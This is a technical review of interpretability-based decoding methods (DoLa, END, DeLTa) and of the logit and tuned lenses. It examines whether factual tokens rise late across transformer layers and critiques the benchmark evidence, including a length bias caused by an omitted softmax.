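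Entropy depends only on the shape of the trajectory. If every probability of token B were ten times smaller, its shares and multiplier would be unchanged. A wrong surname that rises in the same proportions as the right one therefore gets the same multiplier, and END leaves the two in their original order. In the paper's opening illustration, *London* overtakes *Beijing* as host of the 2012 Olympics because it "requires more factual knowledge". But both are city names, and END can move *London* ahead only if its trajectory is more concentrated. The paper doesn't measure whether right names usually have more concentrated trajectories than wrong ones.

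Entropy also ignores the order of the layers. Suppose a third token had probabilities of 0.60, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30 across the five layers. Its probability halves from the first of these layers to the last, yet its entropy is 1.11 and its score is 0.10, higher than the flat token's 0.07. So END measures how concentrated a trajectory is, and it favors growth only to the extent that concentrated trajectories tend to be growing ones.

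END often changes nothing. Wu and colleagues plotted the candidates for the first word of an answer about the biggest airline in the United States, and the most probable ones mostly had low cross-layer entropy already. They say this is typical and take it as a sign that the model usually gets things right by itself. The result also suggests a simpler explanation for low entropy. If readouts from the middle layers spread probability thinly, any token that ends up with high probability will have risen late, whatever kind of token it is.

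### What the benchmark gains measure

Wu and colleagues tested END on Llama-2-7B-chat, the version trained for conversation. They compared it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, with DoLa, and with Activation Decoding, a 2024 method that measures how sharply the words of the context activate a candidate. They used TruthfulQA, with both free-form and multiple-choice answers, the three parts of FACTOR, and two sets of factual questions with short answers, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

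| Test (score in %) | Greedy | DoLa | Activation Decoding | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 39.41 | 48.96 | 46.02 | 61.20 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 33.5 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.83 | 47.88 | 58.47 | 66.53 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.67 | 61.68 | 51.30 | 65.64 |
| FACTOR, wiki | 56.95 | 56.58 | 60.62 | 57.18 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 44.4 | 45.2 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
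| Natural Questions, exact match | 21.8 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 24.0 |

The first row gains almost 22 points, and no other row gains more than 2.5. Most of the 22 points come from a drop in non-answers such as "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA scores as completely truthful and completely uninformative. Under greedy decoding, 58.36% of answers were truthful and 39.41% were both truthful and informative, so 18.95% were truthful but uninformative. Under END, that share fell to 5.51%, which accounts for 13.4 points of the gain. An increase in truthful answers accounts for the other 8.4.

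Qwen-2-7B-Instruct shows this more clearly. Its score for truthful and informative answers rose from 40.76 to 62.06, while its score for truthfulness alone fell from 73.56 to 70.75. The model answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes probable but non-factual words less likely and factual ones more likely. This may well be right, and would explain why answers became more detailed. But the change is in how much the model asserts, and a longer, more specific answer can still be false.

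The model can't decline to answer multiple-choice questions, and its gain on those was 0.9 points, or about seven of the 817 questions. The larger Llama-2 models gained 0.1 and 0.3 points. The comparison isn't quite fair to END, because Wu and colleagues used a λ between 1 and 3 for free answers but only between 0.25 and 0.5 for multiple choice and short answers. With eight layers in the set, the penalty would divide a completely flat token's probability by 8 to 512 for free answers, but by only 1.7 to 2.8 for the other tests. They chose the values on validation data, so stronger penalties presumably didn't help with the other tests.

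I think a benchmark would provide evidence about trajectories only if it included a comparison method that interferes with decoding to a similar degree but ignores the middle layers.

Wu and colleagues' three baselines include no such control, for instance a penalty on common words. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which tested 15 methods on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, suggests that one would matter. None of the earlier decoding methods or learned adapters in its main comparison did better than simply changing the temperature, a setting that makes the output distribution flatter or more peaked without using any middle layer. Asking the model to reason step by step helped far more, by 12 points on 200 TruthfulQA questions.

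### Extending the trend past the last layer

If correct answers become more probable toward the top of the model, a few more layers might make them the most probable. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, first released in March 2025) built a decoding method on this idea. It takes as given that higher layers generally assign higher probabilities to the correct token, an observation it credits to Chuang and colleagues. Its opening figure again shows *Olympia* catching up with *Seattle*, the pair that DoLa used only as an illustration.

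DeLTa works with logits. For each token it takes the logits from some layer M up to the last layer N and fits a straight line by least squares:

ẑ_L(x) = a(x) + b(x) · L

The slope b(x) is the covariance of the logits with the layer numbers, divided by the variance of the layer numbers. The method evaluates the line at a chosen depth L, which may lie beyond the last layer, and applies softmax to the resulting values for the tokens that pass DoLa's plausibility cutoff.

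Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits at layers 30, 31 and 32 are 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 for *Seattle* and 8.0, 9.2 and 10.2 for *Olympia*. *Seattle* has the higher logit at layer 32, the last layer. Straight lines fitted to these values have slopes of 0.2 and 1.1. Extended to layer 32.5, they reach 10.5 for *Seattle* and 10.8 for *Olympia*, so *Olympia* now has the higher logit.

Like DoLa and END, this approach favors tokens whose scores have been rising. In the Sun Yat-sen example, *The* had a steeper slope than *Sun* over layers 28 to 30 (about 2.2 against 1.2), so extending the lines from there would narrow *Sun*'s lead over *The*. The trend can also favor a false answer. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-14B in which the true answer leads from layer 0 to layer 39 and a false one overtakes it only at the final layer.

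He and colleagues tested three models and included a useful control, the raw model with only the plausibility cutoff added. Each cell below gives the score of the raw model, then the cutoff alone, then DeLTa. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K of school math problems.

| Test (raw / cutoff / DeLTa) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Llama-3.1-8B |
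|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 64.1 / 60.7 / 65.4 | 53.8 / 40.9 / 47.0 | 44.0 / 46.9 / 48.9 |
| TriviaQA | 39.1 / 44.1 / 44.1 | 51.3 / 54.5 / 54.1 | 50.0 / 53.8 / 53.8 |
| Natural Questions | 11.5 / 13.0 / 13.0 | 16.0 / 18.2 / 17.9 | 14.0 / 16.4 / 16.4 |
| StrategyQA | 76.9 / 78.1 / 81.2 | 65.3 / 69.7 / 72.5 | 64.0 / 66.0 / 72.1 |
| GSM8K | 78.7 / 81.6 / 81.6 | 31.0 / 35.8 / 38.2 | 42.8 / 47.8 / 50.1 |

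On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the two tests that come closest to plain factual recall, DeLTa never scored higher than the cutoff alone. Its clearest gains over the cutoff were on StrategyQA. The raw model is a poor baseline because it ran without the repetition penalty that He and colleagues applied to every other method.

The settings behind these scores further weaken the link to late-rising facts. For each model and test, He and colleagues used validation data to choose between reading the line at the last layer and reading it half a layer beyond. They read it beyond the last layer in only two of the 15 cases, both on TruthfulQA, for Qwen and Mistral. In five other cases, they fitted the line to just the last two layers and read it at the last one. A line fitted to two points passes through both, so DeLTa returned the model's own logits and did not differ from the cutoff.

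The remaining eight cases, which include all three StrategyQA results and the TruthfulQA result for Llama, fitted a line to three or more layers and took its value at the last layer. He and colleagues call this smoothing, and it can lower the logit of a token that rises late. If a token has logits of 8, 8 and 11 over the last three layers, the fitted line ends at 10.5, 0.5 below the actual value. A token that climbs steadily through 8, 9.5 and 11 keeps its 11. END, by contrast, rewards a late jump. Both methods reportedly improve scores, so we can't tell from the scores which shape goes with true answers.

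He and colleagues also checked how straight the logit trajectories are. For the 50 tokens with the highest final logits, they computed R², the share of a trajectory's variation that a straight line explains. R² rose as the starting layer M moved later, reaching about 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this increase is automatic, since fewer points are easier to fit. Two points always give an R² of 1, and pure noise gives 0.5 on average with three points and about 0.17 with seven. When used for decoding, a curved fit did worse than a straight one, scoring 38.1 against 48.9 on TruthfulQA with Llama. In all three models, answers decoded directly from each of the last eight layers improved with depth. This supports the general idea that later readouts are better, but the test didn't track the right answer and its rivals separately.

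Measurements made for an earlier extrapolation method do not fit easily with the picture of factual answers rising late. In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) extrapolated the probabilities of leading tokens when those probabilities had risen or fallen steadily over the last layers of LLaMA models. Before designing the method, they sampled 100 prompts from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA and tracked the entropy of LLaMA-7B's readouts over the answer tokens. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which contain plain factual questions, the entropy changed slowly in the upper layers, and they concluded that the model had decided early. On TruthfulQA, whose questions they describe as open-ended, the entropy kept changing quickly.

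If factual answers rise late, the factual questions should have shown the later change, but this conflict may be smaller than it looks. Das and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer, including easy ones, and measured change relative to the entropy at the previous layer, which exaggerates small changes when the entropy is already low. In absolute terms, they report the opposite order, with less fluctuation on TruthfulQA than on the other two. They also use "factual" to describe questions, while Wu and colleagues use it to describe tokens.

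## Correct and wrong answers compared on ten models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DoLa works beyond the original LLaMA family. It covered ten models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters, from seven families: Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3, Pythia, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen 2. DoLa clearly helped only two of the ten. For several models, the paper also plotted the probabilities of right and wrong answers across layers, going beyond single examples. In those models, both probabilities began to rise at the same layer.

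### Curves that rise together

On TruthfulQA, Da Silva and colleagues measured, at every layer, the probabilities of the correct answer, an incorrect answer, and the token with the highest logit. Both answers had low probabilities at first, then rose sharply from the same layer. This is closer to the Sun Yat-sen example, where other people's surnames rose along with *Sun*. It is unlike DoLa's drawing, in which *Seattle* is probable throughout and only *Olympia* climbs.

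The finding matters for DoLa because the method depends on how two candidate tokens compare at the earlier layer M. Subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right answer's gives

F(right) − F(wrong) = log [q_N(right) / q_N(wrong)] − log [q_M(right) / q_M(wrong)]

The first term depends only on the final layer. The second term is the earlier layer's entire contribution, and it is zero if the two answers are equally probable at that layer. DoLa then leaves the answers in their original order. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that contrasting with early layers is relatively uninformative.

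Their plots can't quite establish this, because the probability axis runs from 0 to 1 and the second term depends on a ratio. Suppose the final layer gives the right answer 0.30 and the wrong one 0.40, and the earlier layer gave them 0.00001 and 0.001. Both early values would look like zero on the plot, but the right answer's probability has grown 30,000-fold and the wrong one's 400-fold, so DoLa would choose the right answer. Plotting log-probability would have shown whether such gaps exist.

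Da Silva and colleagues also don't specify which token the curves follow. Answers in TruthfulQA are usually phrases or sentences, so two answers about when the Declaration of Independence was signed might share their opening words and differ only in the month. If the curves followed the opening words, they would coincide simply because those words are the same.

These comparisons don't test whether factual tokens differ from function words, because none of the curves is for an easy token at another position. Both correct and wrong names could still rise later than function words.

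### Which models differ

The same-layer rise appears even in LLaMA-7B and Pythia, the two models that DoLa helped, so it can't by itself explain why the method fails on the others. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that the rise comes especially late in newer models, possibly because of a second stage of pretraining on better text at a low learning rate. They checked this on OLMo, whose developers had released intermediate training checkpoints. The curves looked much the same before and after the second stage, and the late rise was already there after 100 billion tokens. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and LLaMA-7B on a trillion, so more training text can't be the whole explanation either.

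The clearest exception is Gemma-2 9B, which Da Silva and colleagues plotted but did not test with DoLa. Its top token has a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. They point out that Google trained this model by distillation, in which a model learns to match a larger model's outputs. A simpler explanation may be that the early top token is just the last token of the prompt. Gemma models share weights between the input embedding and the output matrix, so the readout at layer 0 is close to a copy of the input token, and Sakai and colleagues exclude that layer for this reason.

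Da Silva and colleagues also measured how much each layer changes the residual stream. If r is the running vector and h is what attention or the feedforward network adds to it, their measure, which they call apathy, is

A(r, h) = (1 + cos(r, h)) · (‖r‖ − ‖h‖)

cos(r, h) is 1 when r and h point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. Apathy grows as the running vector becomes long compared with the additions. It seemed to start rising at about the layer where the top token gained probability, and that layer varied between models. However, the paper's readout formula has no final normalization, so part of the match between apathy and probability may come from the running vector's length alone.

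### Where a multiple-choice answer takes shape

The three curves follow a method that Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* to study how models choose among options labeled A to D. They read the probability of each letter at every layer in versions of Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using only questions that the model answered correctly. They also used activation patching to find where the models made their choice. They ran the same question twice, once with the right option under A and once with it under B, and copied the vector at the last position from one run into the other.

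In the instruction-trained Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying the vector after layer 24 switched the model's answer. Copying it from earlier layers did not, except for a small effect at layers 22 and 23 on HellaSwag, one of the question sets. The largest increases in the chosen letter's probability came later, at layers 26 and 29, so the answer was largely determined before it appeared in the readout.

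The answer letter gained probability at nearly the same layers in three very different tasks. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. In the third task, which Wiegreffe and colleagues built themselves, the prompt says that corn is yellow, and the model must pick the color of corn from four options. This requires no knowledge of corn, yet the letter gained probability at about the same depth as in MMLU. In this format, a late rise comes from matching an option to its label, so it is not evidence that the model is retrieving a fact.

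Changing the labels delayed it further. With options labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo at first gave some probability to the absent labels A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the labels in the prompt at layer 29. Qwen made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. Llama did not show this pattern.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found one reason candidates can rise together. In Olmo's late layers, the feedforward networks raised the logits of all four letters by similar amounts, while attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the chosen letter and the rest. Only one to four of the 32 attention heads in a layer noticeably affected any letter.

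The probability curve for the chosen letter ended close to 1 when three solved examples preceded the question. It ended lower without examples, although accuracy was similar.

They caution that a low reading in an early layer doesn't mean the information is missing, so the TruthfulQA curves don't show where the model's knowledge is. The objection to DoLa still holds, because DoLa uses the same kind of readout and can't use information the readout misses.

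### DoLa's original scores

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA using TruthfulQA, which has three multiple-choice scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the one correct option scores highest. MC2 is the share of total probability on correct options when there are several, and MC3 measures how often correct options outrank wrong ones. Each cell gives the score in percent without DoLa, then with it.

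| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| Free answers, truthful and informative | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
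| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points at every model size, but MC1 rose noticeably only for the smallest model. On free-answer questions, the 33B model's truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but its combined score rose because the share of "I have no comment" answers dropped from 38% to 8%.

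### The missing softmax

Much of the MC2 gain comes from how Chuang and colleagues scored the options. An option's usual score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the sum. DoLa's raw score F is the logarithm of a ratio and can be positive, so an extra token can raise the sum. For these scores, Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax in DoLa's formula, which would have turned F back into proper probabilities.

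They disclosed in an appendix that they omitted the softmax only for the TruthfulQA multiple-choice test, because they had found that this improved the results. For LLaMA-7B, they reported an MC2 of 63.8 without the softmax and 52.2 with it, compared with 40.6 for the unmodified model. MC1 barely changed, at 32.2 without the softmax and 31.9 with it. They don't mention length there.

An earlier readout that spreads probability evenly makes the bias easy to calculate. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each has an early probability of 1/V, and

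F(x) = log q_N(x) + log V

The contrast then adds the same bonus to every token, 10.4 nats with Mistral's 32,000-token vocabulary. Suppose a wrong option has four tokens and a total log-probability of −8, and a right option has ten tokens and a total of −20. Ordinary scoring ranks the wrong option higher. With the bonus, the totals become 33.6 and 84, and the right option ranks higher because it is longer. Applying the softmax removes the bonus.

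Da Silva and colleagues showed that length alone can produce such gains. They used only the final layer's logits, shifted them so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax. Each cell gives MC1 and then MC2, in percent.

| Model | Unmodified | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Final layer with length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.7 / 40.6 | 31.8 / 52.0 | 31.6 / 61.8 | 31.8 / 61.5 |
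| Pythia 6.9B | 22.5 / 37.2 | 26.1 / 52.5 | 29.6 / 59.7 | 30.2 / 58.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 / 48.1 | 31.6 / 48.2 | 33.5 / 62.8 | 36.2 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 / 48.8 | 31.7 / 48.8 | 33.2 / 63.4 | 34.3 / 64.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.1 / 39.6 | 25.1 / 39.5 | 31.2 / 61.2 | 34.4 / 51.9 |

On Mistral, DoLa without a softmax seems to add almost 15 points of MC2. With the softmax it adds 0.1.

### The re-evaluation

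Da Silva and colleagues applied the softmax throughout and tried different sets of candidate layers and different values of the plausibility cutoff. These are the best results for each model, in percent.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
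| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

The scores of Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo did not change, as expected if their early readouts were nearly uniform and canceled out of DoLa's formula. These unchanged scores are better evidence of an uninformative early layer than the curves are. Qwen 2 72B's large losses, however, show that the contrast made its ranking worse.

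The lower starting score for Qwen 2 7B in an appendix table, which would turn its loss into a gain, looks like a copying error. All three starting scores there match a DoLa result in another table to four decimals.

The cutoff also affects the result for LLaMA-7B. Da Silva and colleagues measured an MC1 of 25.5 at DoLa's original setting, no better than the unmodified model, and reached 31.8 only without a cutoff. Chuang and colleagues' three scores with softmax (31.9, 52.2 and 28.2) almost match the scores without a cutoff (31.8, 52.0 and 28.0), which suggests that they also ran their multiple-choice test without one. A cutoff can lower scores in this test because excluding a single token all but eliminates the answer option that contains it.

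Seven of the ten models got their best MC1 score without a cutoff. Da Silva and colleagues had already chosen the candidate layers with the cutoff on, so they may have missed better combinations. But they also chose the best settings using scores on the test itself, which favors DoLa.

### Evidence in DoLa's favor

DoLa's gain on LLaMA-7B remains after the correction, and Pythia also improved, although its FACTOR score fell. Chuang and colleagues also tested MosaicML's MPT-7B. With DoLa, 53.4% of its free answers to TruthfulQA were truthful, up from 37.3%, and 46.0% were both truthful and informative, up from 26.6%. The missing softmax can't explain MPT-7B's gain, because a softmax never changes which token ranks first. A drop in truthful non-answers accounts for only about 3 of the 19 points gained in truthful and informative answers. On the small GPT-2 Medium, the FACTOR news score fell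 from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models store too little knowledge for their layers to differ usefully.

Sakai and colleagues argue that the idea is sound but that the contrast layer should be chosen using a better signal. They use attention, the weights a layer gives to earlier positions, averaged over the layer's heads. One rule picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, measured by JSD. Another picks the layer with the most widely spread attention, and a third picks the layer with the most concentrated attention. The rest of DoLa stays the same.

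Sakai and colleagues' results seem to contradict the re-evaluation. On Mistral 7B, DoLa raised MC1 from 30.8 to 35.1 and MC2 from 48.0 to 56.3, and Llama 3.1 8B gained about as much. But they follow DoLa's evaluation protocol and don't say whether they applied the softmax. All three attention rules also gave Mistral an MC1 of 35.0, even though DoLa took its contrast layer from the lower half of the model and the JSD rule from the upper half. If the gain came from facts that enter at a particular depth, moving the contrast layer should change the score. A length bonus would be about the same wherever the early readouts are nearly even.

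The two studies disagree less on FACTOR. Both found no change for Mistral on the news questions, and Sakai and colleagues found almost none for Llama 3.1 8B. Sakai and colleagues report gains of about 4 points for these two models on the Wikipedia questions, which Da Silva and colleagues did not test. Gemma-2 2B lost 21 points on the news questions with DoLa, and every attention rule also lowered its score.

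The choice of layer affected scores on LLaMA-7B. On TruthfulQA, the rule based on concentrated attention mostly chose layers 22 to 30, whereas DoLa usually chose layer 16. The rule scored higher than DoLa on MC2 (62.8 against 56.5) but slightly lower on MC1 (33.4 against 34.6). Chuang and colleagues had seen something similar when they fixed the contrast layer in advance. Layer 30, which they chose by validation and which is two layers before the end, scored higher than DoLa on all three measures. This fits the curves from TruthfulQA, since an earlier layer can help separate two answers only if its readout already distinguishes them. But with fixed layers, the 33B and 65B models scored lower on MC1 than their unmodified versions.

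## Two ways of reading the same layers

On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed near zero in most models until a late layer, then rose together. The models may not have computed an answer before that layer, or they may have represented one in a form that the logit lens can't decode. A lens trained separately for each layer decodes more information from the same vectors, but some of its output comes from its own training.

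### Directions the output matrix misses

To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the normalized vector by the matching number in the token's row of the output matrix, then adds up the results. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, and leave out the normalization. The row for *Paris* is (1, 0) and the row for *London* is (−1, 0), so only the first number in the vector affects the logits. A middle layer computes the capital of France and stores the result as a 3 in the second place, which gives the vector (0, 3). Both logits are 0, and the logit lens gives each city a probability of 0.50. A later layer then copies the 3 into the first place. The logits become 3 and −3, and the probability of *Paris* rises to 0.998. This rise comes late even though the middle layer had already computed the answer and the later layer only copied it.

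*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the early layers of real models may hold low-level information, such as position, that is orthogonal to the output matrix. Hardly any direction can be strictly orthogonal to every row of that matrix, because it has far more rows than the vector has numbers. But a direction that adds about the same amount to every logit also has little effect on the token probabilities, because the softmax cancels out the shared amount.

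### A learned correction for each layer

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, start from the fact that a model's output depends on the vector at layer l plus everything that later layers add to it:

final logits = W_U · Norm(h_l + later additions)

The logit lens sets the later layers' additions to zero. (*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (2026) treats this as one case of a general method for splitting a model's computation into explicit paths and a remainder.) But zero is an arbitrary choice. If later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, training will have adapted the model to it, and the lens should include it as a constant, b_l.

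A constant doesn't help if the layers use different coordinates. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared how the vectors at each layer vary along different directions, and found that the patterns became less alike the further apart two layers were. So they added a matrix A_l that converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

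If A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero, this is the logit lens. In the two-number example, an A_l that swaps the two numbers would make the lens decode *Paris* at the middle layer.

The model stays frozen. Each lens starts as the logit lens, and training then adjusts A_l and b_l over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's readout. The target is the model's final prediction, right or wrong, so the lens learns what the model usually outputs rather than which answers are true.

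### What the logit lens gets wrong

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on the prompt that Belrose and colleagues use as their main illustration. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token, the one the model had just read. In such a model, the next token can't rank first until the input token drops from the top, so its first-crossing layer partly measures how long the input token stays there, for names and function words alike.

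They also measured a bias that is visible only in averages. They averaged each vocabulary token's probability over a large body of text, once in the readout at layer l and once in the final output, and took the KL divergence between the two sets of averages. An unbiased lens would score zero. The logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B scored about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens.

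This kind of bias produces trends in probability trajectories. If a lens at layer 15 gives a token a tenth of its output probability, averaged over all texts, then the token's average probability must rise tenfold by the output. That rise would appear whether or not the later layers added any information about the text. Belrose and colleagues compare this to a forecaster whose changes of mind are predictable, so anyone could make money by betting against the early forecasts.

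The choice of lens can reverse a finding about the layer at which a model settles on its answer. One study compared this layer in Pythia 12B with the point in training after which the model's answer no longer changed, using questions from 11 multiple-choice tests. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. Questions that the model learned later in training therefore tended to settle at later layers under the tuned lens but at earlier layers under the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of the tests and the logit lens on three.

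### GPT-2 under both lenses

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied both lenses to GPT-2 Small, numbering its 12 layers from 0 to 11. He counted how often each lens's first choice was the actual next token in 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The score at the last layer is only 39.0% because that is the model's own accuracy.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
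| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both curves climb most steeply between layers 6 and 9. In the upper half of the layers, the logit lens is about one layer behind the tuned lens, reaching 29.5% at layer 9, a level the tuned lens reaches at layer 8. From layer 9 to layer 11, accuracy rises by 9.5 percentage points under the logit lens and by 4.1 under the tuned lens. More than half of the logit lens's gain over these layers therefore comes from information that a linear correction could already read at layer 9.

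GPT-2 is also a favorable case for the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues say the lens works reasonably well on it, so the lag may be longer in other models. The table doesn't separate factual tokens from easy ones, but Balogh's examples show how much factual tokens can differ. *Lincoln* after "Abraham" ranked first from layer 0, while *second*, in a prompt about the speed of light, didn't rank first until layer 11.

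Two tuned lenses can also give different top tokens for the same layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained more efficient versions on GPT-2 Small by restricting the form of the matrix A_l. One version had as many parameters as the ordinary tuned lens and matched the model's output about equally well, with an average KL divergence of 0.539 against 0.543. Yet the two lenses gave the same top token at only 79% of positions, averaged over the layers. For a version with a sixth of the parameters, agreement at layer 0 was 57%. A claim about which token leads in an early layer therefore depends on the particular lens as well as the type of lens.

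### Where the common words come from

In early layers, the logit lens mostly ranks rare tokens first, while the tuned lens ranks common ones first. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that in Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions at the first layer, but only about 33% of the model's final predictions. The researchers conclude that the model begins with statistical guesses and refines them as it processes the context.

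The lens could be making these guesses instead. Suppose a layer contains nothing useful about the next token, so the lens can do no better than give the same distribution q every time. If p̄(x) is the average final probability of token x, the training loss is

average KL = constant − Σ_x p̄(x) log q(x)

which is smallest when q(x) = p̄(x). The best uninformed lens reproduces the average output.

If a model ends up certain of *the* after 30 of 100 prefixes, and of a different word after each of the other 70, an uninformed lens would give *the* a probability of 0.30 and each of those 70 words 0.01, whatever the prefix. *The* would lead all 100 readouts, although it is the model's final choice in only 30. Those 30 would also count as settled from the first layer, even though that layer contributed nothing. This matters for the early arrival of function words, which the same paper measures with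 the tuned lens.

The researchers tested this objection in two ways. They first checked whether the tuned lens gives common tokens too much probability. In Pythia-6.9B, it didn't. Each token's average probability in the early readouts matched its average in the final output, whereas the logit lens gave common tokens far too little. But an uninformed lens would also pass this check perfectly, as in the example, where *the* averages 0.30 in both the readouts and the output.

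Common tokens contribute most to the training loss, so the lens might learn to predict them well and neglect the rest. In their second test, the researchers retrained the lens and cut the contribution of *the* to the loss by a factor of 1,000. *The* makes up 4 to 5% of the text, and the cut made its contribution similar to that of tokens outside the hundred most common. In Pythia-6.9B, *the* was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers.

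This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that *the* leads only because errors on that token dominate training. A lens that could set each token's probability independently would have given *the* almost no probability. If the cut applied to the token's own term in the loss, the best uninformed estimate of its probability would have fallen from about 5% to about 0.005%.

Something else must be keeping *the* near the top, and the researchers think the early layers themselves favor it. But the lens may also be unable to lower *the* on its own. It acts on a vector of 4,096 numbers, and each of some 50,000 tokens has a row that is multiplied by that same vector to give the token's score. If the rows for common words point partly in the same direction, then raising *of* and *in*, which kept their full weight in training, also raises *the*. Reducing the weight of all the common tokens together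 would be a stronger test than reducing the weight of one, which can't distinguish these explanations.

Common words dominate only in the early layers. The paper also argues that a fault in the lens would not explain this, because every layer's lens has the same training objective, so a fault should show up at every layer. But a lens needs to fall back on averages only where the layer provides little information, so this fallback would also be confined to the early layers.

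A more direct test is to remove the constant b_l, which is the same for every input. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, removing the constant made the tuned lens's readouts almost identical to the logit lens's. The matrix A_l therefore had almost no effect in those layers, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage there came from the constant.

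The input can still affect the readout in these layers because h_l is part of the sum, so Gurnee and colleagues go slightly too far when they infer that the lens ignores it. In GPT-2 Small, the input clearly does affect the readout by layer 0, where the tuned lens scores 9.0%. Always guessing *the* would be right about 4 to 5% of the time on Wikipedia text. On the bare embedding, the lens scores 3.5%, which is no better than that fixed guess. It is still unknown how much of the early preference for common words in Pythia-6.9B comes from the constant.

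The logit lens gives common words too little probability in early layers, so function words seem to settle later than they do. The tuned lens may have the opposite bias, because it may give common words high probability by default. DoLa's heat map for LLaMA-7B used a readout close to the logit lens and still showed function words nearly settled by the middle layers. That readout involved no training, so a fallback on average word frequencies can't explain the result. The heat map covers only one answer, but it is better evidence that function words settle early than an early first-crossing layer under the tuned lens.

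### Normalization and the last layer

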